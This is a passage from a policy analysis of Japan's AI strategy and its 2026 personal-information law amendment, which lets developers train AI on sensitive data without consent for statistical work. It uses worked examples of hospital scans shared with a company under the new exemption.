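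The trade statistics don't list AI separately. Subscriptions to foreign chatbots would mostly count as computer services, which are grouped with communications and information services. Japan's gross payments for the whole group were about ¥4.6 trillion. AI accounted for only part of this, and the timing suggests that part was small. The digital deficit was already large when hardly anyone in Japan used generative AI, and it shrank slightly in 2025 even though the share of people who had used generative AI doubled between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Many people use free versions, and over half of Japanese users told the communications ministry that they used AI partly because it was free or cheap.

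This might change as companies buy more. In April 2025, young officials at the economy ministry published a much-quoted projection that the deficit could reach about ¥45 trillion by 2035. According to Mizuho Bank's market note on the report (2025), this is the upper end of an estimate that also counts foreign software built into goods such as cars. It is therefore not comparable with the ¥6.7 trillion. Suzuki is less sure that the deficit will grow, because AI might replace some of the foreign software subscriptions Japanese companies now pay for.

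The statistics could also improve without Japan depending any less on foreign AI. If an American company builds a data centre near Tokyo and sells AI through a Japanese subsidiary, a Japanese customer's payment counts as a domestic transaction, so the deficit in services falls. Suzuki points out that the money may still leave Japan, either as the subsidiary's profit or as fees for its parent's technology, and statisticians would record it under another heading.

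Even so, Japan earns enough from the rest of the world to cover these payments. The economy ministry's *経常収支及び対内外直接投資の動向* (2026) reports a travel surplus of ¥6.67 trillion in 2025, which almost exactly offsets the digital deficit, and a surplus of ¥32.2 trillion on the current account, Japan's overall balance of trade and income with the rest of the world. Most of the current-account surplus comes from Japanese investments abroad. Some of those profits stay abroad, but a country with so much foreign income does not fit well with the version of the "AI colony" in which foreigners take the gains. *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, a Nippon.com essay, argues that Japan should invest in selected research and meanwhile use existing foreign services to digitise faster. The deficit might then grow because Japan was making good use of those services.

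### State support

The bill that the government defended with the 2023 figures became the AI Promotion Act. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September, as the communications ministry notes in its 2026 white paper. The act created an AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister. It also required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights, and can issue guidance to companies.

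The government's second argument for the act was public unease. The Cabinet Office cited a survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use and 77% wanted regulation. The outline still aimed to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, almost the same words Matsumoto used about the data bill a year later.

The act organises policy, but the large sums of public money come from outside it. In November 2024 then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Earlier that year the economy ministry had approved subsidies of up to ¥50.1 billion for Sakura Internet and up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank to build AI computing capacity. By 2025 the government had also promised about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company trying to make advanced chips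 in Hokkaido.

Ishiba's package averages roughly $9 billion a year, several times the private investment that Japanese AI companies attracted in 2025. But much of it is for chip factories, which take years to build. If Rapidus succeeds, it would address Japan's dependence on foreign advanced chips, for which it has no domestic substitute. The subsidies for SoftBank and Sakura Internet work faster but mostly pay for Nvidia's processors.

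The state also funds model developers and buys models. CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a survey on a personal website, counts about 30 projects in the first two rounds of the government's programme for model developers and 24 in the third. A fourth round opened in January 2026. The survey also reports that in March 2026 the Digital Agency chose models from seven domestic suppliers for Gennai, an AI platform for about 180,000 government staff. They include NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, NEC's cotomi v3, PLaMo 2.0 Prime and a 70-billion-parameter model from ELYZA. ELYZA's model is built on Meta's Llama, so a model bought from a Japanese supplier may still be based on a foreign one.

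Procurement on this scale gives domestic developers a steady customer and officials a fallback if a foreign service stops. But the government isn't trying to do without foreign suppliers. In October 2025 the Digital Agency announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring the company's technology to the same platform. Microsoft said in April 2024 that it would invest $2.9 billion in Japan over two years, largely in computing capacity for AI and cloud services.

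Foreign companies' data centres in Japan make AI services faster and can keep data in the country, but they offer limited protection against losing access. The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so hosting the models in Japan would not have exempted Japanese users.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Downloadable models would protect Japan from such an order much better. They are also common. Stanford HAI found that notable models in 2025 were most often released through the developer's own servers, and next most often as unrestricted open weights. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Stanciuc reports that China has narrowed the American lead in AI to a few percentage points. Benchmark scores may overstate the ability of models whose developers trained with those tests in mind. Still, a Japanese organisation that lost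 every American online service could download a strong model, if not the best, and run it on its own computers.

This is the best evidence against the minister's warning, because it means Japan can still have nearly up-to-date AI even if it falls far behind in developing it. Models that Japanese developers have trained from scratch are smaller than the largest Chinese ones, so for demanding work the likely substitute for American AI is a downloaded foreign model, adapted to Japanese if necessary.

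The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips, so a country short of computing capacity couldn't fall back on them for all its hospitals and offices within a week. Some ministries and defence contractors would also refuse a Chinese model, perhaps because they worry about its political slant or about hidden behaviour that outsiders can't easily find by inspecting billions of parameters. American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss avoid most of that worry, but future versions would depend on an American company being willing to keep publishing them.

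The importance of using the newest model depends on the work. An official summarising documents would barely notice a slightly weaker one, but it might matter to a bank searching its software for flaws, since attackers with a newer model could find them first. Japan had wanted Mythos for this kind of work. Matsumoto's premise is strongest for such uses, where being slightly behind is itself dangerous, and for chips, which Japan can't download as it can some models.

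## Whether consent rules held Japanese developers back

Changing the APPI helps Japanese developers only if they are short of data partly because of its consent rules, which is the third premise of the argument behind Matsumoto's warning. The change doesn't provide the chips or money they are also short of. The consent rules apply until the main part of the amendment takes effect.

### When the law requires consent

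A company in Japan can collect ordinary personal information, such as names and job titles, without the person's consent. The APPI requires the company to decide what it will use the information for, and to announce that purpose or tell the people concerned. It normally needs their consent to use the information for anything beyond that purpose.

Two other rules matter more to AI developers. Article 20(2) requires consent to acquire sensitive personal information, and Article 27(1) requires consent to provide personal data to third parties. Both articles have exceptions for academic research, for protecting life, and for public health when consent is hard to obtain.

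Article 20(2) also exempts information that certain people or bodies have made public, including the person concerned, government bodies, academic institutions and news organisations. A developer can therefore copy a patient's own blog about her cancer or a newspaper's report of a conviction, but not a neighbour's public post about the patient's illness.

### Crawling the web

Developers of language models collect much of their text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Some of the billions of pages they collect will mention people's illnesses and criminal convictions. A filter can look for the names of diseases, but it can't reliably tell whether the patient or someone else wrote a post. A strict filter also removes medical advice and court reporting that the model should learn from. Asking for consent first is impractical, since the developer seldom knows who the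 people are until it has downloaded the page.

In June 2023 the PPC told OpenAI how to handle the problem. Its notice, dated 1 June and published the next day, repeated that OpenAI must not acquire sensitive personal information without consent unless an exception applied. It then set out four steps for collecting training data:

1. Take measures to keep sensitive personal information out of the material.
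2. Reduce whatever gets in as soon as possible after collection.
3. If some still turns up, delete it or make the people unidentifiable before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting such information from a particular site or supplier if the person concerned or the PPC asks, unless there is a good reason to refuse.

The PPC also told OpenAI to explain to both users and non-users of ChatGPT, in Japanese, what it used personal information for.

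The notice did not order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT or retrain its models. The second and third steps deal with the sensitive information that will get past the filters, so in practice the PPC was asking for a thorough clean-up. That takes engineering time and removes some useful text. But Article 20(2) forbids acquiring the information, and deleting it afterwards doesn't undo the acquisition. A cautious company could follow all four steps and still not be sure it had obeyed the law. In *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* (2025), the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo argues that it is extremely hard to prove a training dataset contains no sensitive information, and that the law should be written on the assumption that it does.

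### Scans from fifty hospitals

Suppose a company wants to train a model to spot a rare cancer on chest scans. Fifty ordinary hospitals each have 4,000 suitable scans, and one scan in a thousand shows the cancer. Together the hospitals have about 200 examples, but each has only about four.

To rely on consent, the hospitals would have to contact up to 200,000 patients. If 40% agreed, about 80 examples would remain, and they might not be typical, since the sickest patients may be the least likely to answer a letter. In *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法* (2026), the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe describes the same difficulty for companies that compile statistics from other firms' customer records. He writes that such services can cover tens of millions of people, that asking them all for consent afterwards is unrealistic, and that using only those who agree biases the sample.

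A scan can still be personal data after the patient's name is deleted because, as Watanabe explains, the PPC judges whether data are personal from the provider's position. If a hospital can easily match the nameless scan to its own files, it is handing over personal data, even if the company could never work out whose scan it was. The company has four main ways to avoid asking each patient for consent.

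| Route | What the company can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised data | Use the scans for its own product, once nobody can identify the patient or restore the original record | Processing by the hospital, and possibly the loss of rare details |
| Outsourcing | Analyse scans on a hospital's behalf | It can't use them to train its own product |
| Academic research | Work with a university on a joint study | Product development alone doesn't qualify |
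| Medical data law | Obtain records through a government-certified operator | An application, fees and dependence on which hospitals take part |

Anonymisation works better for a table of common diagnoses than for a collection of rare tumours. A hospital may have to remove an unusual age or diagnosis because it could identify a patient, but that detail may be needed to train an AI model. Pseudonymisation, a lighter treatment, keeps more detail and lets a hospital use its own records for new purposes, but the hospital normally can't give the pseudonymised records to a company.

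Outsourcing works because the law treats a contractor as part of the hospital's own operation, so handing over the scans doesn't count as third-party provision. The hospital has to supervise the contractor. Watanabe reports that, under PPC guidance, a contractor can't use the data for its own purposes, and he gives training its own AI as an example. The contractor also can't match a patient's records across clients. It can calculate totals for each hospital and add them together, which is enough to count cancer cases but not to train a commercial model on all 200 examples.

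Under the research exception, an ordinary hospital can give scans to a university that needs them for academic research, and the university can share them with a company in a joint study. The purpose only has to be partly academic. University hospitals can also use the exception for their own research, but ordinary hospitals can't. According to Shimpo, developing a product is not academic research under the PPC's guidelines, and he wants clearer rules on when joint work with a company qualifies. A company that hopes to sell its model would have to start a joint project without being sure that it qualifies.

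The fourth route is the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, in force since 2018. A hospital notifies its patients and lets them refuse, then passes identifiable records to a government-certified operator. The operator can link a patient's records from different hospitals, anonymise them and supply them to companies. Since 2024, operators have also been able to supply pseudonymised records, which keep more detail, but only to government-certified users. This route comes closest to what the company needs, and critics have asked why the new exemption should be looser. But hospitals don't have to take part, so an operator may not have the scans the company needs.

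### The arguments for and against change

The PPC's secretary-general explained its reasoning to a government panel on 27 January 2026. According to the Council for Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform's *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2026), he said crawlers pick up sensitive information however finely developers set their filters. He also argued that analysing many records for general tendencies carries less risk for individuals than using someone's record to sell to that person or treat them differently, so the law need not require consent in the same way. Companies would instead have to tell the public what they were doing with the data.

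Katsuya Uga, a professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo and a leading authority on information law, thinks the old rules particularly discouraged conscientious companies. In Business Lawyers' interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), he says such companies hesitate because it is unrealistic to get consent from everyone whose sensitive information a crawler might pick up. He also calls the rule requiring consent to share personal data with third parties a shackle on AI developers, who need large datasets. But he thinks the amendment's penalties are too weak, so he isn't simply taking industry's side.

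By April 2025 the PPC had collected views on the proposal from eight experts and 22 groups, including business federations, consumer organisations and medical associations. Its summary doesn't attribute individual comments. Several submissions supported the exemption but with lighter conditions. According to one, announcing a data-sharing deal in advance could attract hostile coverage and end the project even if it posed little risk. According to another, the proposal might not help much, because developers might still have to remove identifying details and guarantee that nothing would leak.

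Others who made submissions called the change premature. One said that people should always decide how their own information is used, whatever the purpose. Another pointed out that a duty to use data only for statistics would not restrain a recipient that never meant to obey it, and proposed outside certification. A third, writing about medical records, objected that hospitals could hand over records with patients' names attached, asked who would check that the finished statistics no longer identified anyone, and warned that patients might stop trusting their doctors. That would also be bad for developers, because patients who distrust their doctors may leave things out, which would make the records worse.

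The two sides disagree about whether losing control of one's data is itself a harm. If it is, using a patient's scan without asking wrongs the patient even when nobody misuses it. If harm begins only when someone exposes, judges or contacts the patient, training a model on well-secured scans does little harm.

### How the PPC's policy changed

This disagreement also shaped the PPC's review of the law. The PPC published an interim report in June 2024, and its January 2025 plan records 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations and individuals. That autumn it went back to first principles and asked which risks the law should guard against. Its summary of the hearings with 11 experts and 17 groups lists four:

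- someone judges or sorts people using their data
- someone uses the data to approach them directly
- others learn what they want to keep private
- they lose control over their data

Most of those consulted thought all four mattered and wanted a balanced response.

The PPC then took the direct effect on the individual as its starting point for deciding when to require consent. In January 2025 it added consent for statistical work to the issues it wanted to settle soon, and according to its timeline, it published a proposal two weeks later, on 5 February. The proposal contained the core of the later exemption, including a rule that companies could collect sensitive information themselves only if it was already public.

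The government took up the proposal in its national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. The plan called for an early bill to make such AI development easier (PPC slides, January 2026).

The PPC's policy of 9 January 2026 kept the exemption largely intact but weakened the sanctions that were supposed to accompany it. It included only a narrow surcharge and postponed lawsuits by consumer groups. One supporter had told the PPC in 2025 that the looser rules, the surcharge and the lawsuits were an inseparable package. Someone who accepted the 2025 proposal because of its safeguards could therefore reasonably have opposed the 2026 bill.

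### The evidence that consent was the obstacle

The most concrete testimony came from a representative of the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association at the January 2026 meeting. He said that in quite a few cases, medical data held by the health ministry or Japan's medical research agency went unused because patients had agreed to further use but it was unclear whether that included commercial use. He hoped the exemption would help. His example supports the premise that consent rules held developers back, but only for data already collected, because better-worded consent forms would avoid the problem with future patients.

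Otherwise, the case for the premise rests mainly on expert judgement. The PPC wrote in its slides that demand for pooling data from several companies is growing, but gave no figures. Nobody at the meeting named a particular AI project that the APPI had stopped. The PPC also didn't cite, in its summary of opinions or its January policy, a survey asking developers whether consent rules held them back more than a lack of money, computing power or staff. This doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because companies rarely announce projects they have abandoned, and a project that a lawyer discourages at the first meeting leaves little record.

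Some members of the panel doubted that there was much pent-up demand for data. According to the minutes, Mieko Tanno, a consumer adviser, said people used to blame the APPI for holding back the use of data. The government was now removing that obstacle, she said, but had presented fewer practical examples than she had expected. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, recalled that demand had been hard to find. Hitachi's representative said it was very important for public bodies to standardise their data. They were mainly discussing the companion bill on government-held data, so their remarks apply only indirectly to AI training. Still, permission to combine hospital records won't be enough if hospitals record the same diagnosis in incompatible ways.

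In the communications ministry's survey, Japanese companies making an organised effort with AI were less than half as likely as American ones to have used their own data in a model, which also counts against the premise. A company using its own records doesn't have to provide them to a third party, though it may still need consent if it goes beyond the purpose it announced. The consent rules therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap. A shortage of skilled staff or usable records seems more likely to explain the rest.

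For web text, the consent rules do not explain well why Japan fell behind the United States. The PPC applied Article 20(2) to OpenAI, which went on to build some of the world's best models. Japanese companies such as Stockmark also trained large models from scratch under the old rules. The rules burdened Japanese developers slightly more, since they use more text about people in Japan and may worry more about a regulator in Tokyo. But the difference would have to be far larger to explain much of the gap.

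The claim that consent rules held developers back is more convincing for medical AI. A developer can't make up for missing scans by buying more chips, and fifty hospitals may hold examples that aren't on the web. An exemption could therefore improve Japanese diagnostic models considerably without doing much for Japan's position in general-purpose AI, which most people would assume Matsumoto meant by "falling behind".

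### What happened when Japan relaxed copyright

Japan already has permissive rules for training AI on copyrighted works. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, without the copyright owner's permission. The main condition is that the purpose must not be to enjoy what the work expresses, as a reader enjoys a novel. The exception also doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, such as copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

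The rule took effect almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, and it was unusually generous. In the European Union, copyright owners can reserve their works from commercial data mining. American developers have relied on the broad doctrine of fair use and have had to defend that reliance in court. If permission to use data were what a country most needed, Japan should have had a head start in language models.

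Japan did not produce leading AI models despite its copyright exception for data analysis. It is missing from Stanford's chart of notable AI models for 2025. The chart includes South Korea, whose copyright law has no specific exception for data analysis, and France, which is subject to European restrictions. Japan's better recent results, such as the small LLM-jp-4 models, came years after the exception and with public funding.

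So legal permission to train on data was not enough to make Japan competitive. The comparison can't show that Article 30-4 was useless, because without it Japanese developers might have built fewer models or spent more on licences. A defender of the new law could add that the copyright test doesn't isolate the effect of legal permission, since a page that developers could copy under Article 30-4 might still contain sensitive information that the APPI barred them from collecting.

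The analogy is also weaker for hospital records than for web text. Article 30-4 opened up material that developers around the world could mostly download anyway, so it gave Japanese companies little that their rivals lacked. Hospital scans are scarce and private, so access to them might give a developer a real advantage. But unlike with a public web page, the developer needs the owner's cooperation to get a copy. The amendment removes the need to ask patients, but it doesn't require hospitals to share their scans.

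## What the law lets AI developers do without consent

The 2026 amendment keeps the consent rules but exempts one kind of work, which the Japanese text calls 統計作成等, roughly "creating statistics and the like". Article 2(13) defines that work, and Article 30-2 sets out what organisations may do for it. Under the exemption, a developer may collect sensitive information for itself only if the information is already public, but a hospital or a shop may give the developer records that were never public, in some cases with people's names still in them.

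### What counts as statistics

Watanabe breaks Article 2(13) into five conditions, and a project has to meet them all:

1. It starts from a large amount of information.
2. It extracts details of the items that make up that information, and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them.
3. The result describes tendencies or characteristics of the whole.
4. The result is not information about an individual.
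5. PPC rules recognise this kind of work as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

The first condition sets no numerical threshold. Watanabe says that an analysis of 100,000 people's shopping meets it, but a judgement of one person's creditworthiness does not. A developer studying a disease with 300 known patients in Japan falls between these examples. The developer could argue that the condition concerns the amount of information, not the number of people, and that 300 full medical histories contain a great deal of it.

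AI training should easily meet the second condition, but merely storing records wouldn't. For example, a company wouldn't meet it by building a database of 100,000 medical histories for doctors to look up.

The third and fourth conditions both concern the result. A finding that a certain kind of shadow on the lung is more common in smokers over 60 describes the whole collection of scans. The parameters of a model trained to recognise such shadows usually do too, but an estimate of one person's medical history does not.

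The fourth condition also catches results that look general but describe one person. Suppose a table gives average blood pressure by village and age group, and one village has only one resident over 90. The average for that group is that resident's own blood pressure. Watanabe and colleagues explain that the APPI doesn't treat statistics as information about individuals as long as they no longer correspond to any particular person. The average in this example fails that test because it still corresponds to the one resident.

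The requirement that data be unidentifiable applies to the results of the analysis, not to the data the developer receives. According to Watanabe, the government told the lower house committee on 12 May that the bill set no advance limit on which personal data an organisation could receive, and no general duty to process them first. Raw records with names, device numbers, map coordinates, times and medical histories could qualify if the recipient used them only to produce results that no longer corresponded to particular people.

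A developer can't always be sure it has achieved this, because AI models sometimes retain details of their training data. The government said a developer that had taken the necessary and reasonable technical measures would not automatically break the law if some link to an individual survived, for instance because a patient had a rare combination of characteristics. Whether a developer meets the fourth condition therefore depends partly on the effort it made.

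The fifth condition gives the PPC considerable control over the exemption's scope. In its supplementary resolution, the lower house committee asked that nobody interpret "creating statistics" so narrowly that the exemption shrank in practice. The upper house committee instead asked for a proper interpretation, and added that safeguards should take account of the risk that an AI model might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. In August 2026 the PPC produced a draft overview of what cabinet orders and its own rules would have to settle (個人情報保護委員会, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について*, 2026). Watanabe expects those rules to define when AI development counts as statistics, so how the exemption applies to particular projects depends partly on them.

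### Collecting what is already public

The first permission, in Article 30-2(1), covers developers who collect sensitive information themselves, typically with a crawler. They do not need consent if the information is public when they collect it and they will only use it for statistical work or supply it to someone else for statistical work. They must first publish a notice with their name and a description of the work.

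Watanabe's examples of public information are illnesses or beliefs that people disclose on their own public profiles, and facts in newspaper articles or published interviews. Developers could already collect most of this under the old exceptions, so the new permission matters more for the rest of the open web. The old exceptions did not cover a neighbour's public post about a patient's illness, but it now appears to qualify because the condition is that the information is public, regardless of who published it.

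This part of the permission is harder to defend, since the patient never chose to publish anything. A defender could say that anyone can already read the post, and that a model learning general patterns from millions of pages adds little to the harm the neighbour has done. The patient might answer that a company shouldn't use one person's indiscretion to build its product.

The test is whether the information was public when the developer collected it. If the neighbour deletes the post the next day, copying it was still lawful. But the developer can't take the same fact from a closed database and then rely on the public post, because the exemption covers only information it obtained from a public source.

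The notice must stay up as long as the developer handles the information. The developer must normally announce any real change in advance, though it can report a new company name shortly afterwards. Watanabe expects notices to give the sources of the data, the kinds of information involved, the statistical work, any transfers to others and a contact point. This could be awkward for language-model developers, whose data and plans often change partway through a project. To be useful to a patient, a notice would have to describe its sources more specifically than "the internet" without listing every website, which could take millions of lines.

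The developer can then use the information only for the work it has announced. It can't pass a list of people with depression from its AI team to its marketing department, or use the list to decide whom to hire. Watanabe also thinks the PPC's 2023 instructions to OpenAI will remain a guide to good practice. But if a developer meets the exemption's conditions, copying a page that mentions someone's illness no longer breaks Article 20(2). That removes much of the legal uncertainty that cautious companies faced.

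### Handing over records that are not public

The second permission, in Article 30-2(5), lets one organisation give personal data to another without consent if the recipient needs them for statistical work. The data don't have to be public. Companies, sole traders, national bodies and local governments can be recipients, as can foreign companies that meet extra conditions.

The hospital doesn't always have to remove names. Watanabe reports that the government rejected a general duty to delete or pseudonymise because many records are unstructured. A computer can easily delete a column of names from a spreadsheet, but finding every name in 20 years of doctors' notes is much harder, and the government thought a blanket duty would burden hospitals too much. However, the recipient must need the data for its statistical work, so a hospital breaks the law if it carelessly leaves in names that are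 plainly unnecessary and easy to remove. The government also said several times that PPC rules and guidelines would steer organisations towards deletion, pseudonymisation or privacy-enhancing technologies before they transferred data or trained on it.

In practice, developers should rarely receive a clean spreadsheet of names, but they might often receive names buried in free text. This distinction is sensible for a hospital with limited staff, though free-text notes may also contain the most private details, such as a remark about a patient's marriage.

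The two permissions compare as follows.

| | Collecting public information, Article 30-2(1) | Receiving data from another organisation, Article 30-2(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Sensitive information that is public at the time | Personal data, public or not, including sensitive data |
| Public notice | From the developer | From both the provider and the recipient |
| Written agreement | None | Must state that the transfer relies on Article 30-2(5) |
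| Permitted use | The announced statistical work, or supply for it | Only the announced statistical work |
| Passing the records on | Generally banned, but the collector can supply them once for statistics under Article 30-2(5) | Generally banned, and the recipient can't use the exemption to pass them on again |

A company that receives records under the exemption can't use it to pass them on. If a hospital gives scans to company A, for example, company B would have to get them from the hospital, which would need to publish another notice and make another agreement. Recipients also have the APPI's usual duties to keep data secure and supervise their staff and contractors.

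These restrictions don't apply to the trained model in the same way; if they did, the exemption would be nearly useless for commercial AI. If the model meets the definition, its parameters aren't information about individuals, so the developer can sell, license or publish it.

An organisation that shares a person's records publishes a notice instead of asking for their consent. Watanabe reports that, according to the minister responsible for the bill, finding the notice doesn't give that person the right to tell the provider not to use their data. In this respect the exemption protects people less than the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, which lets patients refuse. The notice may still help journalists, researchers and the PPC see who is sharing which data. Both committees asked the PPC to publish information about these projects as well, which might save people from searching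 each company's website.

Critics in parliament objected that the exemption, unlike the medical data law, requires no government certification. The government replied that the APPI applies to every industry, that the exemption covers only statistics, and that certification would limit who could use the exemption and defeat its aim of encouraging data use. This is a fair argument against certifying every shop that wants to analyse its sales, but it is less persuasive for medical records, because parliament could have required certification for those alone.

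A related provision, Article 31-3, covers information about people that doesn't identify them by itself, such as browsing history or a phone's location. For example, an advertising company may know which web pages a browser has visited but not whose browser it is, while a retailer can match the browser to a customer's account. Under the existing rules, the advertising company must check that the customer has consented before it gives the retailer the browsing history, because the history will become personal data once the retailer has it. Article 31-3 drops that requirement for statistical work, on similar conditions. If the retailer receives the history as personal data, it must keep its notice up to date, use the data only as announced and not pass it on.

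Many companies won't need the exemption. A shop can outsource the analysis of its customers' purchases without giving public notice. Watanabe advises companies to check whether outsourcing is enough before they consider the exemption. The amendment adds Article 30-3, which directly prohibits a contractor from going beyond the work it was hired to do. Under the exemption, the shop doesn't have to supervise the recipient, but it must give public notice and have a written agreement. The exemption is mainly useful to developers that want to train their own products on the data, because outsourcing still doesn't allow this.

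### Where particular AI projects fall

Watanabe sorts projects by whether the output relates to a particular person, regardless of whether they are called "statistics" or "AI training". The table follows his assessment and adds the government's answer on advertising.

| Project | Under the exemption |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a general model on a large collection of data | Allowed, if it meets the other conditions |
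| Fine-tuning a model on particular people's preferences or histories | Unclear, and may become use of information about individuals |
| Estimating one patient's health risk and showing it to the patient | Unclear, needs careful examination |
| Scoring individual job applicants | Excluded in principle |
| Inferring a person's politics, medical history or creditworthiness | Excluded or high-risk |
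| Aiming advertisements at individuals | Excluded |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large collection of data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set, usually to make the model better at something specific. Whether the exemption applies depends on more than which of these a company is doing. If a company fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 patients' notes so that it understands medical abbreviations, the model is still learning something general, but if the company fine-tunes it on one customer's purchases to predict what that customer will buy next, the model is learning about that customer.

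The exemption also fits poorly with systems that look up a person's file each time they answer a question. The developer of such a system might not change the model's parameters. The model receives the personal data with the question and returns an answer about the person.

The job-applicant and patient examples are harder to classify than the table suggests, because each project has two stages. First, a developer trains a model on many people's records. Then someone uses the model to judge one person. This second stage falls outside the exemption in both cases. But a hiring model's parameters describe tendencies among past employees, much as a medical model's parameters describe tendencies among past patients. If only the parameters mattered legally, training either model could count as statistics.

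The fifth condition may separate them. Watanabe's examples of projects that fail it are those aimed at discrimination, at selecting people or at soliciting them, which suggests that the intended use matters as well as the form of the result. The government has partly addressed the problem through the APPI's separate ban on improper use. Watanabe reports that, in a debate about school and health records, an official said it would be illegal to make and release a model while foreseeing that it could lead to unlawful discrimination. But many hiring models don't discriminate unlawfully, so their developers would still need to know whether PPC rules allow the training.

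Watanabe thinks the exemption still won't readily allow a company to match the same person's records across several services, or against its own customer database. That may be stricter than Article 2(13) requires, because a developer could match records as an intermediate step and still produce a general result. The restriction would matter a great deal in medicine, where a model that predicts whether a stroke patient will recover may need the scan from one hospital and the outcome from another. If PPC rules adopted Watanabe's view, a developer would have to get such linked records through the medical data law.

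### An example: 100,000 scans from one hospital

Suppose the exemption is in force, and a general hospital in Nagoya has 100,000 chest scans with doctors' notes. A company in Tokyo wants to use them to train a model that detects lung cancer. Neither plans to contact the patients.

First, the company's entire use of the records must be statistical, and training the model qualifies if PPC rules recognise it. If the company also wanted to find patients for a drug trial, it would need consent or another legal basis for the trial, because it would then be using the records to select individuals.

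Next, the hospital decides what the company needs. The scans, diagnoses, patients' ages and later outcomes are useful. The hospital must delete names, addresses and telephone numbers, because the company doesn't need them and those columns are easy to remove. It replaces each patient number with a random one, so that each scan stays linked to the right notes. Some scans may have a name printed in the corner, which software can usually cover.

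Identifying details are harder to remove from the notes. One might mention that a patient's daughter, a teacher at a named school, noticed his cough. A program can remove most names but will probably miss nicknames, misspellings and clues like this one. Under the government's explanation, the hospital can still hand over the notes if the company needs them and the hospital has removed the details that it easily could. If the company only needed to know whether each scan showed cancer, the hospital could supply a yes-or-no label and keep the notes, which would be safer for the patients.

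The hospital and the company then each publish a notice that names both of them and describes the project. Watanabe recommends a contract clause requiring them to agree on the wording, because conflicting notices could put the transfer in doubt. They also sign a document stating that the transfer relies on Article 30-2(5). The hospital would be wise to ask how the company will store the scans and to reserve the right to inspect. If the company misused the records, a hospital that had simply accepted the company's word might face a surcharge too.

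The hospital still has to consider its doctors' duty of confidentiality, which is separate from the APPI. The health ministry told parliament that a transfer under the exemption isn't automatically lawful under that duty. The transfer must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and complying with the exemption counts in its favour. A cautious hospital might therefore hesitate even though the APPI no longer requires consent. The upper house committee asked for revised medical guidelines to explain how the exemption relates to confidentiality and to the ethical rules for medical research.

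The company receives the data, trains the model on, say, 80,000 scans and tests it on the other 20,000. The test's useful result is an overall figure, such as the share of cancers the model found. The company has to run the model on each patient's scan to calculate that figure, but it has no reason to keep the individual predictions afterwards. An engineer who looks up a neighbour's record out of curiosity breaks the law, because the government said that even a quick glance for another purpose counts as misuse.

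Suppose the test reveals a tumour that the hospital missed. Warning the patient would not be statistical work, so the company couldn't rely on the exemption. It would need another basis, such as the APPI's existing exception for protecting someone's life. The company may also be unable to tell whose scan it is, in which case only the hospital could identify the patient from the random number. A sensible contract would set out how to handle such a case.

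Once the model works, the company can sell it to hospitals across Japan, but it can't sell them the scans. If it later wants to use the same scans for a model that detects tuberculosis, it doesn't need the patients' consent for that either. Patients who thought the first project was worthwhile have no more power to refuse the second. The second project must still count as statistics, and the company and the hospital normally have to publish the change before the new work begins.

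When a doctor at another hospital runs a new patient's scan through the finished model, the ordinary rules, not the exemption, apply to that patient's data.

The amendment would give the Nagoya hospital another option, because it also extends the academic-research exception to ordinary hospitals and other medical institutions. According to Watanabe, the revised rules centre on joint research and exclude projects whose real purpose is to develop a product or find customers. A genuine study with a university or a company might qualify. But a company whose main aim is to sell a cancer detector would more naturally use the statistics exemption.

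### Data held by the government

The companion law that the upper house passed on the same day lets private businesses use data held by the state. It does this by amending two existing laws, one on digital administration and one on information processing. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's outline, the prime minister issues guidelines on the priority fields and on data security, and a business submits a plan for a service that would make people's lives more convenient. If the plan fits the guidelines, the minister responsible for that field certifies it.

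A certified business can then ask the minister or another national agency for the data it needs, and can combine that data with data from private companies. This formal process is useful when an agency would otherwise ignore a request or refuse it out of caution, but it doesn't entitle the business to receive the data.

Certification is also meant to remove legal doubts before the business starts. The minister can consult the PPC on whether the plan complies with the APPI, and other agencies on whether it complies with other laws. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, will advise certified businesses on keeping the data safe. The companion law also adds a chapter of penalties to the law on digital administration. These rules must take effect within 18 months of promulgation, so probably before the main part of the APPI amendment.

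The companion law could help AI developers get data that the statistics exemption can't supply, such as official maps. But it is stricter about maps than the exemption is about patient records. A company that wants the state's maps has to submit a plan and get it approved, while a company that wants a hospital's patient records needs only the hospital's agreement and a published notice. The government could defend the difference by arguing that certification entitles a company to request data from the state, whereas the exemption only removes a prohibition and leaves the hospital free to refuse, though the patients whose records it shares cannot.

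## The risks to the people whose data are used

The fourth premise behind Matsumoto's warning is that easing the consent rules does acceptably little harm to individuals. A patient whose hospital shares her records under the exemption could suffer in three ways. Someone could steal or lose the raw records, or extract facts about her from the finished model. Even if neither happens, she loses her say over how others use her medical history. A protection against one of these harms often does not protect against the others.

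### Leaks of raw records

When a hospital gives a company 100,000 scans, the hospital keeps its own copy, so the data can be stolen from either place. The finished model may be harmless, but Shimbun Akahata pointed out in an editorial against the bill that the raw data used to train it still exist.

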